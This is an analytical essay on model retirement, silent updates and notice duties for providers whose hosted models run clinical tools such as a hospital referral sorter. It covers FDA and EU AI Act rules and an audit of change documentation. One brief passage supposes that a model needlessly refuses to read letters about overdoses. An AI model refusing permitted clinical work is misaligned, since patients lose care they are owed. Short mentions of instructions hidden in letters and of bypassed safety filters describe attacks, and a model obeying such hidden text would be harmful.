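An automatic upgrade can be a large change. When Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots in March 2026, it upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a later-generation model. For the referral tool, it is safer for the model to stop working at retirement, because the software can detect the error and send every letter to a booking clerk. After an untested upgrade, the list would look normal even if it contained mistakes. An automatic upgrade is probably fine for a tool that drafts appointment reminders.

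A manufacturer can also lose a setting when it moves to a new model. Anthropic's interface version of 21 October 2026 removed the temperature setting, and requests that include it fail. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, even through older versions of the interface. A manufacturer that validated its tool at temperature zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot use that setting on the recommended replacement. It would have to measure run-to-run variation again before setting its alarm thresholds.

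A patch to the serving software can change a model's answer on a borderline letter, so Microsoft's assurance that security patches do not affect outputs is stronger than the evidence supports. Microsoft may mean only that it does not intend its patches to change the answers.

Preview models have the weakest terms. OpenAI may retire one with about two weeks' notice, and Microsoft forces customers onto a replacement or shuts the model down. In spring 2025 Google redirected a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version, so the date in the name did not guarantee a fixed version.

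People who use chatbots directly may also get little warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, but keep it available to software developers. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom versions of ChatGPT they had set up. A clinic that had written its own instructions for one of these versions had about nine weeks to check them on another model.

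### The "Silent Updates" audit

Retirement notices cover a model's last day but not changes made while it is in service. Abraham and Bucknall audited how well companies document both, scoring nine that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and, more briefly, seven hosting services (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

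The scorecard has 29 questions on version names, release notes, differences between a company's chatbot and its developer service, model retirement, safety tests, repeatability and outside monitoring. One person scored the answers from public documents and ordinary use of the services, saving more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where current documents were not enough, the audit used archived copies up to a year old. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently.

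OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. The average was 16.4. Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because it has no comparable chatbot and two questions did not apply to it. Among the hosting services, Fireworks AI met two of four criteria and the others each met three.

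| Practice | Companies that follow it |
|---|---|
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documents changes in behaviour for each version | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Marks the changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes in a form that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
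| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9, and only partly |
| Names the snapshot that runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Companies document new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. The referral tool's manufacturer is therefore more likely to read about a price change than about a change in how the model formats its answers, though the formatting change matters far more to the tool.

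Safety results are also hard to match to a product. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but developers request models by names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not list which snapshot produced each score, so a manufacturer that cites it in a risk assessment cannot show that the scores describe the model in its tool. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, although some of its figures on dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal versions.

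The total scores are a poor basis for choosing a supplier. They measure what companies disclose, so a company that changes its models every week and documents each change would outscore one that changes nothing and publishes little. They also include points for things a manufacturer may not need, such as comparisons between models released together. The answers on snapshots, behaviour changes and retirement are more useful than the ranking.

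### Medical papers about retired models

Model retirement also affects the published evidence that hospitals and manufacturers rely on. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how soon the models in medical research are retired. They searched PubMed for original research published from 2022 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o to find the models named in 61,077 abstracts. Human reviewers checked 50 extractions and found them 96.2% accurate on average.

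The analysis covers the 50 models that appeared most often. They had 8,931 mentions across 5,242 papers, counting a paper once for each model it used. Commercial models that researchers cannot download made up 77.7% of the mentions, and OpenAI's models alone made up 65.7%.

In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. In 2.9%, the model had already been retired by publication. Among models with a known retirement date, the average gap between publication and retirement was 546 days, or about 18 months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest example, since a third of the 172 papers that named it appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

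The 41.6% figure is now too low because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one. If all 1,318 mentions of GPT-4o came within two years of its retirement, the share would rise to about 56%. The true share is between these two figures, probably closer to 56%, because most of the mentions in the study date from 2025 and 2026.

However, the study used the original vendors' retirement dates, and some models stay available longer on other platforms. Bedrock listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore until 13 November 2026, more than a year after Anthropic retired it. A team with an active account there could still have repeated an experiment. The study also did not cover the body of each paper, where researchers may have named a more exact version.

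A manufacturer looking for published evidence will often find good studies of models it can no longer buy. A hospital that chooses a tool because of a 2025 paper on GPT-4 should ask for results from the model the tool uses now.

### Eighty-four days of work and sixty days of notice

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the March model. An illustrative timetable for moving the referral tool to the June model might look like this:

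| Step | Time | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the tests and adapt the prompt | 2 weeks | 14 |
| Specialists review the letters on which the two models disagree | 4 weeks | 42 |
| Silent running: the June model reads live letters, but staff do not see its marks | 4 weeks | 70 |
| Sign-off by the manufacturer and hospitals | 2 weeks | 84 |
| FDA review, if the change needs a new submission | 90 days | 174 |

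The FDA's 90-day goal for a 510(k) excludes the time a manufacturer spends answering the agency's questions, so the total wait may be longer.

| Notice | Time left after 84 days of work | Time left after 174 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (about 183 days) | 99 days | 9 days |
| 92 days, as for GPT-4o | 8 days | 82 days short |
| 60 days | 24 days short | 114 days short |
| 45 days | 39 days short | 129 days short |

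Anthropic usually gives 60 days' notice, which is also its minimum. All five of its retirement announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days. The notice for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 23 November to 22 January, so a hospital would have to find specialists for the review over Christmas, during the winter rush.

The manufacturer can save two weeks by keeping its tests ready. It can save another four by doing the silent running during the specialists' review, since silent running does not affect patients. The work then takes 42 days, which fits within the 60. But if the specialists find a fault that requires a new prompt, both steps have to start again with only 18 days left.

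A new FDA submission cannot be completed within 60 days, however well the manufacturer prepares. An authorised change plan would remove the 90-day review, but the draft plan for the referral tool requires the old snapshot to stay available for 90 days after the switch, so following the plan would also take at least 174 days.

So the manufacturer has to start work on a replacement before the provider gives notice. Suppose a model lasts exactly a year, the manufacturer starts testing it on the day of its release, and the FDA clears the new version of the device on day 174. The manufacturer then has to start work on the next model by day 191, 17 days after hospitals begin using this one. If the model lasts 18 months, as on Azure, the gap is about 200 days. For a device that needs clearance at every change, a longer guaranteed life is more useful than a few extra weeks of notice.

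### Why vendors retire models

Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Serving a large model means keeping its weights loaded on expensive chips, even when few customers use it. Microsoft also moves capacity from old models to new ones. OpenAI describes its newer models as safer and more capable, and its other reasons for retiring old ones are declining use, better reliability and a simpler choice for developers. Amazon has scaled back several of its Nova models to concentrate on a new one, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*.

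These are sensible reasons for a general business, and hospitals benefit when capacity goes to better models. But vendors can sometimes keep old models running. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Bedrock has kept models running at a higher price. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate and prevents researchers from continuing some studies. Cost is probably the main obstacle, and a customer with a regulated device may be willing to pay more than one with a consumer app.

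### The June 2026 withdrawal

A pinned model can also become unavailable even when its provider wants to keep offering it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Customers regained access on 1 July.

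Few regulated clinical tools could have depended on models that new, because manufacturers need months to validate one. If the referral tool had depended on one, its 50 hospitals would have had to sort about 27,000 letters by hand in those 19 days. At two minutes per letter, that is roughly 18 hours of work for each hospital, which is manageable if staff know they may have to do it. Staff could not as easily take over from a tool that handles thousands of messages a day.

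No notice period would have helped, because a provider's promise does not bind a government. A second cloud platform might not have helped either, if the order covered the model wherever it ran. The safer backup is another company's model, or an open-weight model on the manufacturer's own machines, that the manufacturer has already tested on the same letters and has any legally required permission to use. It also has to be available to customers already. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and by August it was recommending that model to GPT-5 users.

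## What the law already asks of model providers

OpenAI's six months' notice and Anthropic's 60 days are commercial terms, not requirements of medical device law. Under American device law, a manufacturer is expected to obtain a promise of notice from its suppliers, but a model provider isn't obliged to make one. The EU's AI Act directly requires model providers to give information to companies that build on their models, but no provision expressly requires them to warn those companies before a model changes.

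| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires | Notice before a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device quality regulation | Device manufacturer | A written agreement with the supplier, "as applicable" | Only if the model provider agrees to give it |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider | Up-to-date information for companies that build on the model | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Model providers that sign it | Updated documentation, and answers to requests within 14 days | No |
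| AI Act, Article 25(4), for devices from August 2028 | Manufacturer and supplier | A written agreement on the information and help the manufacturer needs | Arguably, but with no set period |

### Supplier agreements in device quality rules

Clause 7.4.2 of ISO 13485, which the US device quality rules adopted in February 2026, covers purchasing. It requires, "as applicable, a written agreement that the supplier notify the organization of changes", as quoted in Advisera's *Purchasing information* (2022), an answer on a consultancy's forum. The supplier must give notice before making a change, but only if the change affects whether the product still meets the buyer's specified requirements.

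The earlier US rule called for an agreement on notice "where possible", according to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device companies. The ISO clause is stronger because it requires notice before the change, but it is also narrower, since the old wording covered changes in general.

The clause's protection therefore depends on what the manufacturer specifies when it buys. If the referral tool's maker orders "a model that reads and writes English", a retrained model still meets the requirement, and the provider doesn't have to give notice. If the maker specifies a model that catches 95% of urgent referral letters, the provider cannot tell which changes matter, because it has never seen the letters. The maker would do better to specify things the provider controls and can observe, such as the weights, their numerical precision, any hidden system prompt and the filters. Any change to one of these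 would require notice, whether or not the provider expected it to matter.

The clause binds the manufacturer, not the provider. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) covers companies that make finished devices. It does not apply to makers of components, although the FDA encourages them to consider it. Components include software "intended to be included as part of the finished, packaged, and labeled device". A hosted model is never packaged, so it may be better described as a service than as a component. In either case, the provider is not making a finished device, though it would be if it began selling its own referral-sorting device.

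If the manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally adulterated, and the FDA can act against the device and whoever is responsible for the failure. A model provider doesn't break any rule by refusing to promise notice of model changes, so the legal risk stays with the manufacturer.

Several other countries base their device quality rules on the same standard. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, is revising advice on suppliers that its predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force, issued in 2008. The draft, IMDRF's *Guidance on the Control of Products and Services Obtained from Suppliers* (2026), lists commercial software and AI among the things a manufacturer might buy. It advises manufacturers to match their control of a supplier to the risk and says they cannot delegate ultimate responsibility. The draft is educational, and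 the regulators do not intend inspectors to use it to judge compliance.

### When the provider offers only standard terms

The referral tool's maker has little power to negotiate. Its 50 hospitals together receive about 10,000 letters a week. At the $0.0016 per call that Li gives for a strong model, sorting those letters earns the provider about $16 a week, or $830 a year. Negotiating a single clause could easily cost the provider more than that in lawyers' time.

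Small device companies have had this problem with other suppliers. A Class I manufacturer whose suppliers would not sign agreements asked whether a purchase order would be enough. Advisera's *Is vendor agreement mandatory for ISO 13485?* answers that a purchase order is enough if it contains the purchasing information, but that the two companies should also exchange emails to ensure the supplier will report relevant changes. This is one practitioner's opinion, and it assumes that somebody at the supplier reads the emails. A manufacturer that opens an account on a model provider's website may never deal with a person.

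The manufacturer can still use the provider's published terms. IMDRF accepts that a company may document its controls in contracts, quality plans or other documents, and describes control as a balance between managing the supplier and checking what it delivers. For a model hosted on Anthropic's standard terms, the manufacturer could file a dated copy showing at least 60 days' notice of retirement and a promise not to alter the weights. The manufacturer would also record that Anthropic can change its filters and routing, and would run its own tests to check for the effects of such changes.

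Whether this satisfies an inspector probably depends on the tool. The words "as applicable" give the manufacturer some discretion, and a reference set and a nurse who rereads the items sorted as routine would be a reasonable substitute for a signed promise. For a tool that advises patients on insulin doses, the same file would look inadequate. Its maker should find a supplier that will sign such a promise, or run an open-weight model itself.

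Purchasing controls also apply to a downloaded model, even a free one, because the standard's definition of a purchased product does not require payment. But nobody else can alter the manufacturer's copy, so the manufacturer mainly needs to hear about faults that the developer discovers later.

Buying a model through a cloud platform puts another company between the manufacturer and the model provider. The platform may be more willing than the provider to sign an agreement, particularly with a large customer, but it can pass on only the warnings it receives. IMDRF notes that a manufacturer's controls may have to extend further when a supplier subcontracts work. The manufacturer should therefore ask whether the platform's own contract with the model provider includes notice of changes.

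European manufacturers may also have difficulty with the unannounced audits that notified bodies carry out under the Medical Device Regulation at least once every five years, at suppliers' premises where appropriate. A standard account with a model provider is unlikely to give auditors the right to enter the provider's premises unannounced.

### What the AI Act makes model providers disclose

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act comes closest to giving model providers a direct duty to the makers of clinical tools. A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must draw up information about the model, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The information must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may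 protect its trade secrets.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It applies whatever the risk class of the finished product, so it also helps the maker of a note-writing assistant that no device regulator oversees. Most open-weight models released under a free licence are exempt, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as a systemic risk.

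Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is for, the systems it can go into and its acceptable use policy
- its release date, distribution methods and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- how it works with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a system
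- where applicable, the type and source of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer selected it.

The referral tool's maker could use some of this to check whether the acceptable use policy allows medical triage and whether a 40-page letter fits within the model's input limit. But the list does not include test results, a history of changes, a retirement date or advance notice of an update.

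The requirement to keep documentation "up to date" also has no deadline, and a provider could revise a page on its website without telling anyone. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat further training by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the duty to maintain the documentation continues through updates. But an update that made the model worse at sorting letters about children might leave every entry on the Annex XII list correct. The manufacturer would then have to argue that it no longer had a good understanding of the model's limitations. That argument is much stronger if the provider knew about the decline and did not disclose it than if the provider had never tested the model on anything similar.

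A manufacturer that thinks a provider has broken these rules can complain to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

### The 2025 Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that signed in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

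The transparency chapter adds detail to Article 53. Providers fill in a standard documentation form and revise it when the information changes, including for updated versions of the same model. They keep earlier editions for ten years after the model's release. They publish a contact for requests from companies that use the model, and promise to answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if those companies need the information to understand the model or comply with the Act.

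If the referral tool's test results fell without explanation, its manufacturer could use that contact to ask whether the provider had changed the weights, precision or filters in the past week. The provider might refuse to answer, citing confidentiality, or could take two weeks to reply. If the change had doubled the miss rate, the 50 hospitals would miss about 80 more urgent letters in those two weeks. The manufacturer would therefore have to withdraw the tool or switch models before learning the cause.

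Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models also report to the AI Office on dangers such as help with biological weapons, both before release and when the risks change materially. These reports do not go to device manufacturers, and they do not cover problems such as a fall in accuracy on referral letters.

### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the AI Act offers the best argument in EU law for notice of model changes. It requires the manufacturer of a high-risk AI system and a third party that supplies a component or service for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to comply fully with the Act.

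The wording appears to cover model providers. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models", and excluding those models from the exemption would be pointless if the rule didn't cover them.

The Act also requires a high-risk system to perform consistently, at an appropriate level of accuracy, throughout its life. A manufacturer can hardly ensure this, or decide whether it has substantially modified its tool, if the model may change without the manufacturer knowing. Notice of changes is therefore arguably part of the information the manufacturer needs, and notice given after a change would often come too late.

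But Article 25 does not mention notice or set a period for it, so a provider could offer a week's notice or argue that its public changelog is enough. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms that could fill this gap. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not list Article 25 among the provisions whose breach carries its standard fines, so national rules would probably set the penalty for a supplier that refused to cooperate. Since Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules, it should not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

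Even with those limits, Article 25(4) improves the manufacturer's position. Under ISO 13485, a provider can decline to sign an agreement, but from 2028 both companies will have a duty to reach one.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, published on 18 August 2026, creates no obligations for model providers. It is not guidance and does not change policy, so manufacturers cannot rely on the ideas in it. The FDA says the paper does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future applications or address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt those ideas.

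The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 comments received, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is working on guidance, but Covington warns that formal policy could take several months or years. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy developed through individual decisions. The FDA accepted the first PCCPs as early as 2020, before Congress had provided for them. The first few manufacturers to negotiate terms for a hosted model could likewise set the pattern for others.

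Arnold & Porter describe a range of options for handling changes to a device after it goes on sale, from recording the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before making it. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is another possibility. The table applies these options to the referral tool.

| Option | A planned move to the June model | A silent update under the March model's name |
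|---|---|---|
| Record in the quality system | The manufacturer tests the June model, records the results and switches | The manufacturer records the change once it finds it |
| PCCP | The manufacturer follows the tests in its plan | The plan can set out what to do after detection |
| FDA authorisation first | The manufacturer waits for the FDA's decision | The manufacturer cannot comply, because the change has already happened |

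Prior authorisation, the strictest option, depends most on the model provider because it can protect patients from a change only if the manufacturer knows about the change early enough to apply. Sixty days' notice would be too short.

In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes can stay within the manufacturer's quality system, and in Question 24 it asks about changes that a third-party model developer makes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the consultancy raised the second problem in October 2024, when it published questions for the FDA. One was whether nightly test runs would be enough to catch a cloud company changing a model unexpectedly. The FDA has now asked the whole industry about the general problem but has not endorsed an answer.

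The paper does describe how a manufacturer might judge a change once it knows about one. The manufacturer would repeat the tests that the device passed before sale and compare the new results with the old ones. The FDA lists ten areas these tests could cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, giving consistent results when someone rewords the input, and working equally well for different groups of patients. Needless refusals count as failures, so the repeat tests should reveal whether the June model declines to read letters about overdoses, even if it sorts every other letter correctly.

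The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. The same would apply to an AI grader, so the manufacturer presumably could not use one of the developer's models to approve another.

### More monitoring in exchange for less evidence

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if its manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. It is considering this because it thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the traditional way, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

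Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of monitoring under discussion. The manufacturer could periodically repeat its tests against preset thresholds, have clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for a decline in performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model. The FDA asks who should do this monitoring and whether AI programs could do some of it.

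Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one model version months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as long as the device is in use and catches failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells help with building such monitoring, so it would benefit from the policy, but it is right that a study of one model version is poor evidence about the next.

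Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Under the current quality regulation, a design change prompts a manufacturer to verify a released device again, but a model's performance can drift without one.

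Notice from the model provider would matter more if a tool were sold with less evidence behind it. Suppose the referral tool's maker tests 150 urgent letters before sale instead of 600, and the tool marks 96% of them. The margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points either way, compared with 1.6 for 600 letters. The maker plans to collect the other 450 urgent letters from live use, by having clinicians reread a random 5% of all letters. Across the 50 hospitals, clinicians would reread 500 letters a week, about 50 of them urgent, so collecting the 450 would take about nine weeks.

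After four weeks the provider updates the model without notice, and sensitivity falls to 92%. By the end, 350 of the 600 urgent letters come from the old version and 250 from the new one. The combined sensitivity would be about 94%, which is too low for the old version and too high for the one now in use. If the provider had given notice, the maker would have known to restart the count.

### Foundation model device master files

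A device master file is confidential information that a supplier gives the FDA, and the programme for such files already exists. The FDA is asking whether model providers and cloud platforms should use it voluntarily for foundation models. It would work like this:

1. The model provider sends the FDA a file about its model.
2. It authorises the referral tool's maker to refer to the file.
3. The maker refers to it in its own application.
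4. The FDA's reviewer reads the file alongside the application, but the maker never sees it.

In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to how the FDA handles drug capsules. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy them. The FDA must know what is in the capsule before it can judge the drug, so the capsule maker gives the recipe to the FDA alone.

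The FDA has been extending this approach to models used in drug development. In 2025 it sought comments on a type of drug master file for models that support generic drug applications. The FDA explained that the file's holder could let several applicants rely on its model without disclosing the details to them. *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025), from the law firm Covington, suggests using drug master files for AI models whose developers will not open them to drug companies.

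For medical devices, Hall Render says a foundation model's file might include the architecture, the sources of the training data, known failures, health-related test results for different groups of patients, safety guardrails, the availability of audit logs and commitments about updates. One file could serve every manufacturer that uses the model, which would save work for them and the FDA. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

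The commitments about updates matter most here, but they could be much less useful if they are kept secret. If the provider promises the FDA 90 days' notice of any change, but only in the confidential file, the referral tool's maker will not know what the provider has promised or when it has broken the promise. The provider could solve this by publishing the commitment or by repeating it in the document that authorises the maker to use the file.

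Under the federal drug regulation 21 CFR 314.420, a company that changes its drug master file must notify, in writing, everyone it has authorised to refer to it. The FDA's device regulations define master files but do not appear to require the same notice. If the FDA adopted a similar rule for foundation models, the referral tool's maker would hear about any change that altered the file. It still might not hear about a new safety filter, unless the file described the filters in enough detail for the change to make it out of date.

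An applicant that relies on a supplier's master file may also not know why its application is delayed. RAPS reports that CPC, an industry group, complained about this problem for products that combine drugs and devices. When the FDA finds a problem in a supplier's file, it may discuss it with the supplier but tell the applicant late or not at all. CPC suggested that the FDA notify the applicant within a day, without revealing confidential details. Without such a rule, the referral tool's maker could wait months for clearance because of a fault in a file it has never read, while the model's retirement date approaches.

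### Why a provider might not bother

The FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and in Question 25 it asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A capsule maker has a strong reason to file because its customers, drug companies, cannot get their drugs approved without the information. A general model provider earns most of its money elsewhere. A hundred customers the size of the referral tool's maker would bring in only about $83,000 a year.

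The provider would also have to keep the file current. Some providers release several models a year, and a file on the March model would contain little information about the June one. Unless the provider ran a separate service for medical customers, every commitment in the file would limit what it could change for all its customers.

Innolitics thinks a master file could still help a provider compete, because manufacturers would prefer a model that made their devices easier to clear. It says the FDA's minutes from a 2024 consultation had already suggested the master file programme for a model inside another company's device. Preparing the file may also take less work than it seems, because the FDA would accept existing model cards, the summaries that many developers publish with a model, and a provider that sells in Europe has already had to document its model's architecture and training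 data under the AI Act. The provider would mostly have to add the health-related test results and the promise about updates, and only the promise would constrain its business.

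## What notice a model provider should owe

A customer worth $830 a year gives a model provider little commercial reason to promise notice, so the case for a duty has to rest on patients' safety. The argument has five premises:

1. A clinical tool's validation holds for the configuration that the manufacturer tested.
2. Model providers alter parts of that configuration.
3. Only the provider knows when it makes a change and what it changes.
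4. Manufacturers and hospitals cannot detect every harmful change in time.
5. Notice costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five claims are true, model providers should give notice. That conclusion also assumes that a company whose own action creates a hidden danger should warn the people exposed to it, at least when a warning is easy to give.

Notice can mean telling customers about a change, such as by emailing them that a filter has changed, or giving them time to prepare, such as three more months on the old model while they test the new one. Telling customers costs a provider little, but keeping an old model available is expensive because it occupies chips that could serve a new one. The case for requiring providers to inform customers is therefore stronger than the case for requiring them to keep old models available.

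### When the frozen model is the less safe one

Even given the first premise, a validated tool may still need to change its model. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group for technology companies, warned the FDA that rules built for physical devices could force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" and undermine rapid safety updates.

Freezing a model can harm patients. Suppose the March model misses 4% of urgent letters and the June model would miss 3%. The referral tool's 50 hospitals together receive 1,000 urgent letters a week, so the June model would catch ten more every week. Six weeks of testing before the switch would mean 60 more missed letters. If the manufacturer also had to wait for the FDA, and the whole process took 174 days, about 250 more would be missed in total. An old model is also vulnerable to tricks attackers have learned since its release, such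 as hiding an instruction in a letter. And it lacks information about newer medicines or guidelines unless the tool supplies it.

These are good reasons not to freeze a model indefinitely, but they don't justify changing it without notice. Nobody knows whether the June model misses 3% or 8% until somebody tests it on referral letters. If the provider announces the model early and lets customers try it, the manufacturer finds out sooner and patients spend less time with the worse version. A manufacturer that pins a snapshot should therefore also set a date for testing the next one. Providers should be free to retire old models eventually, since a right to keep using them indefinitely would mostly help manufacturers that want to avoid paying for tests.

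### Security fixes

Providers alter configurations less than the second premise might suggest, because a snapshot's weights seem to stay fixed. Most of the risk for a tool that calls a snapshot comes from changes to the filters, hidden prompts, routing and numerical precision.

Some of those changes are urgent. If attackers have found a way past a safety filter, giving 30 days' notice of the repair would publicize the vulnerability and leave it unfixed for a month. Any sensible notice duty needs an exception for such repairs.

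The exception only has to cover the timing of the notice. The provider can repair the filter and tell its customers immediately afterwards, without describing the attack, so that the manufacturer knows to run its test letters that day. OpenAI did much the same with its image-encoding repair in September 2026.

### What providers know and what they can keep secret

A provider might reply to the third premise that it knows what it changed but not whom the change could hurt. It sells one model to thousands of businesses and may not know that one of them uses it to sort referral letters, so it can't judge whether a new filter matters to a patient with a cough.

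The provider can report which layer changed, when, and what its own tests found, and leave the manufacturer to work out what that means for patients. A provider that wants to know which customers use its model clinically could add a box to its sign-up form for them to declare it. A manufacturer that doesn't tick the box has a weak claim to any notice beyond the public changelog.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because rivals can learn something about a provider's costs from an announcement about numerical precision. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that Together AI already publishes the precision of each model it hosts, and they conclude that other hosts withhold this information by choice, not because of a technical limit. Together AI states that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq runs the same model without disclosing the precision. Together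 AI's practice is good evidence that disclosure is feasible, but weaker evidence that it would have no downside for OpenAI or Anthropic, since Together AI competes partly on hosting open models whose designs are already public.

A provider can give notice of a change while disclosing few secrets. For example, "We replaced the filter for biological hazards, and it now blocks more documents" does not reveal the filter's wording or training data. On many services, it already costs a rival a few dollars a year to detect that something changed. The provider can give the regulator any sensitive details in confidence, through a device master file.

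### The manufacturer chose its supplier

On one view, the referral tool's manufacturer should do more testing and complain less about the model provider. It chose to build on a hosted model when it could have downloaded an open one and kept a copy. It also collects the revenue from hospitals and remains legally responsible for the device.

The manufacturer should pay for its own clinical tests and monitor the provider's model. A manufacturer that uses an alias or a preview model in a clinical tool takes an easily avoidable risk, so the provider owes it less notice.

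A device manufacturer can't choose a supplier that gives full notice if none offers it on standard terms. Its own tests can't replace notice, because they can miss rare faults and may run days after the change. The manufacturer can be responsible for its device and still be owed a warning, just as an airline is responsible for the safety of its flights and still expects the engine maker to tell it about a redesigned part.

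### What a notice costs and who reads it

Suppose writing and sending one notice takes ten hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $1,500. Suppose also that one model change in 50 doubles the referral tool's miss rate, and that notice lets the manufacturer catch the decline two weeks earlier. The tool would then miss 80 fewer urgent letters after such a change, an average of 1.6 fewer for each notice sent. The provider would spend about $940 per missed letter prevented, or about $94 if ten similar tools relied on the same model.

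These figures are invented, and not every missed letter harms a patient. If only one change in 500 were harmful, the cost would be ten times as high, but still modest compared with the cost of treating a cancer found four months late. The fifth premise is therefore fairly safe when it is applied to providing information. It is less safe when applied to providing more time, because keeping an old model available for an extra six months could cost the provider hundreds of thousands of dollars.

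Notices can also be too frequent to be useful. A provider that makes five changes a week and sends a notice for each will send 260 a year, and recipients will soon stop opening them.

Software, rather than people, can read the change notices. The provider publishes each change in a feed, and the tool's software runs the 400 test letters after every entry. The 260 runs would cost about $160 a year, and a second reference set would keep false alarms rare. The provider can keep emails for changes to the weights, retirements and anything it expects customers to notice.

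Abraham and Bucknall propose sorting changes by the response each should require. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new safety evaluation. A smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a system prompt, filter or routing policy, would require a log entry within a fixed period, even if no one had measured an effect.

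For clinical tools, the rule about components is the most useful of the three, because it doesn't depend on the provider's judgement of what matters. The other two depend on thresholds and a fixed set of test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall admit that their thresholds are illustrative and that providers may learn to do well on the chosen prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. A model could pass every general test and still get worse at sorting letters about children.

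### What commenters told the FDA

In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies commented on the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper. The commenters disagree more about who should be responsible for a device than about whether responsibility matters.

Vaidya reported that hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for these devices. "Technology companies" could mean the device manufacturer, the model provider or both. If the FDA made only the manufacturer responsible, the manufacturer would still need someone to tell it about the model.

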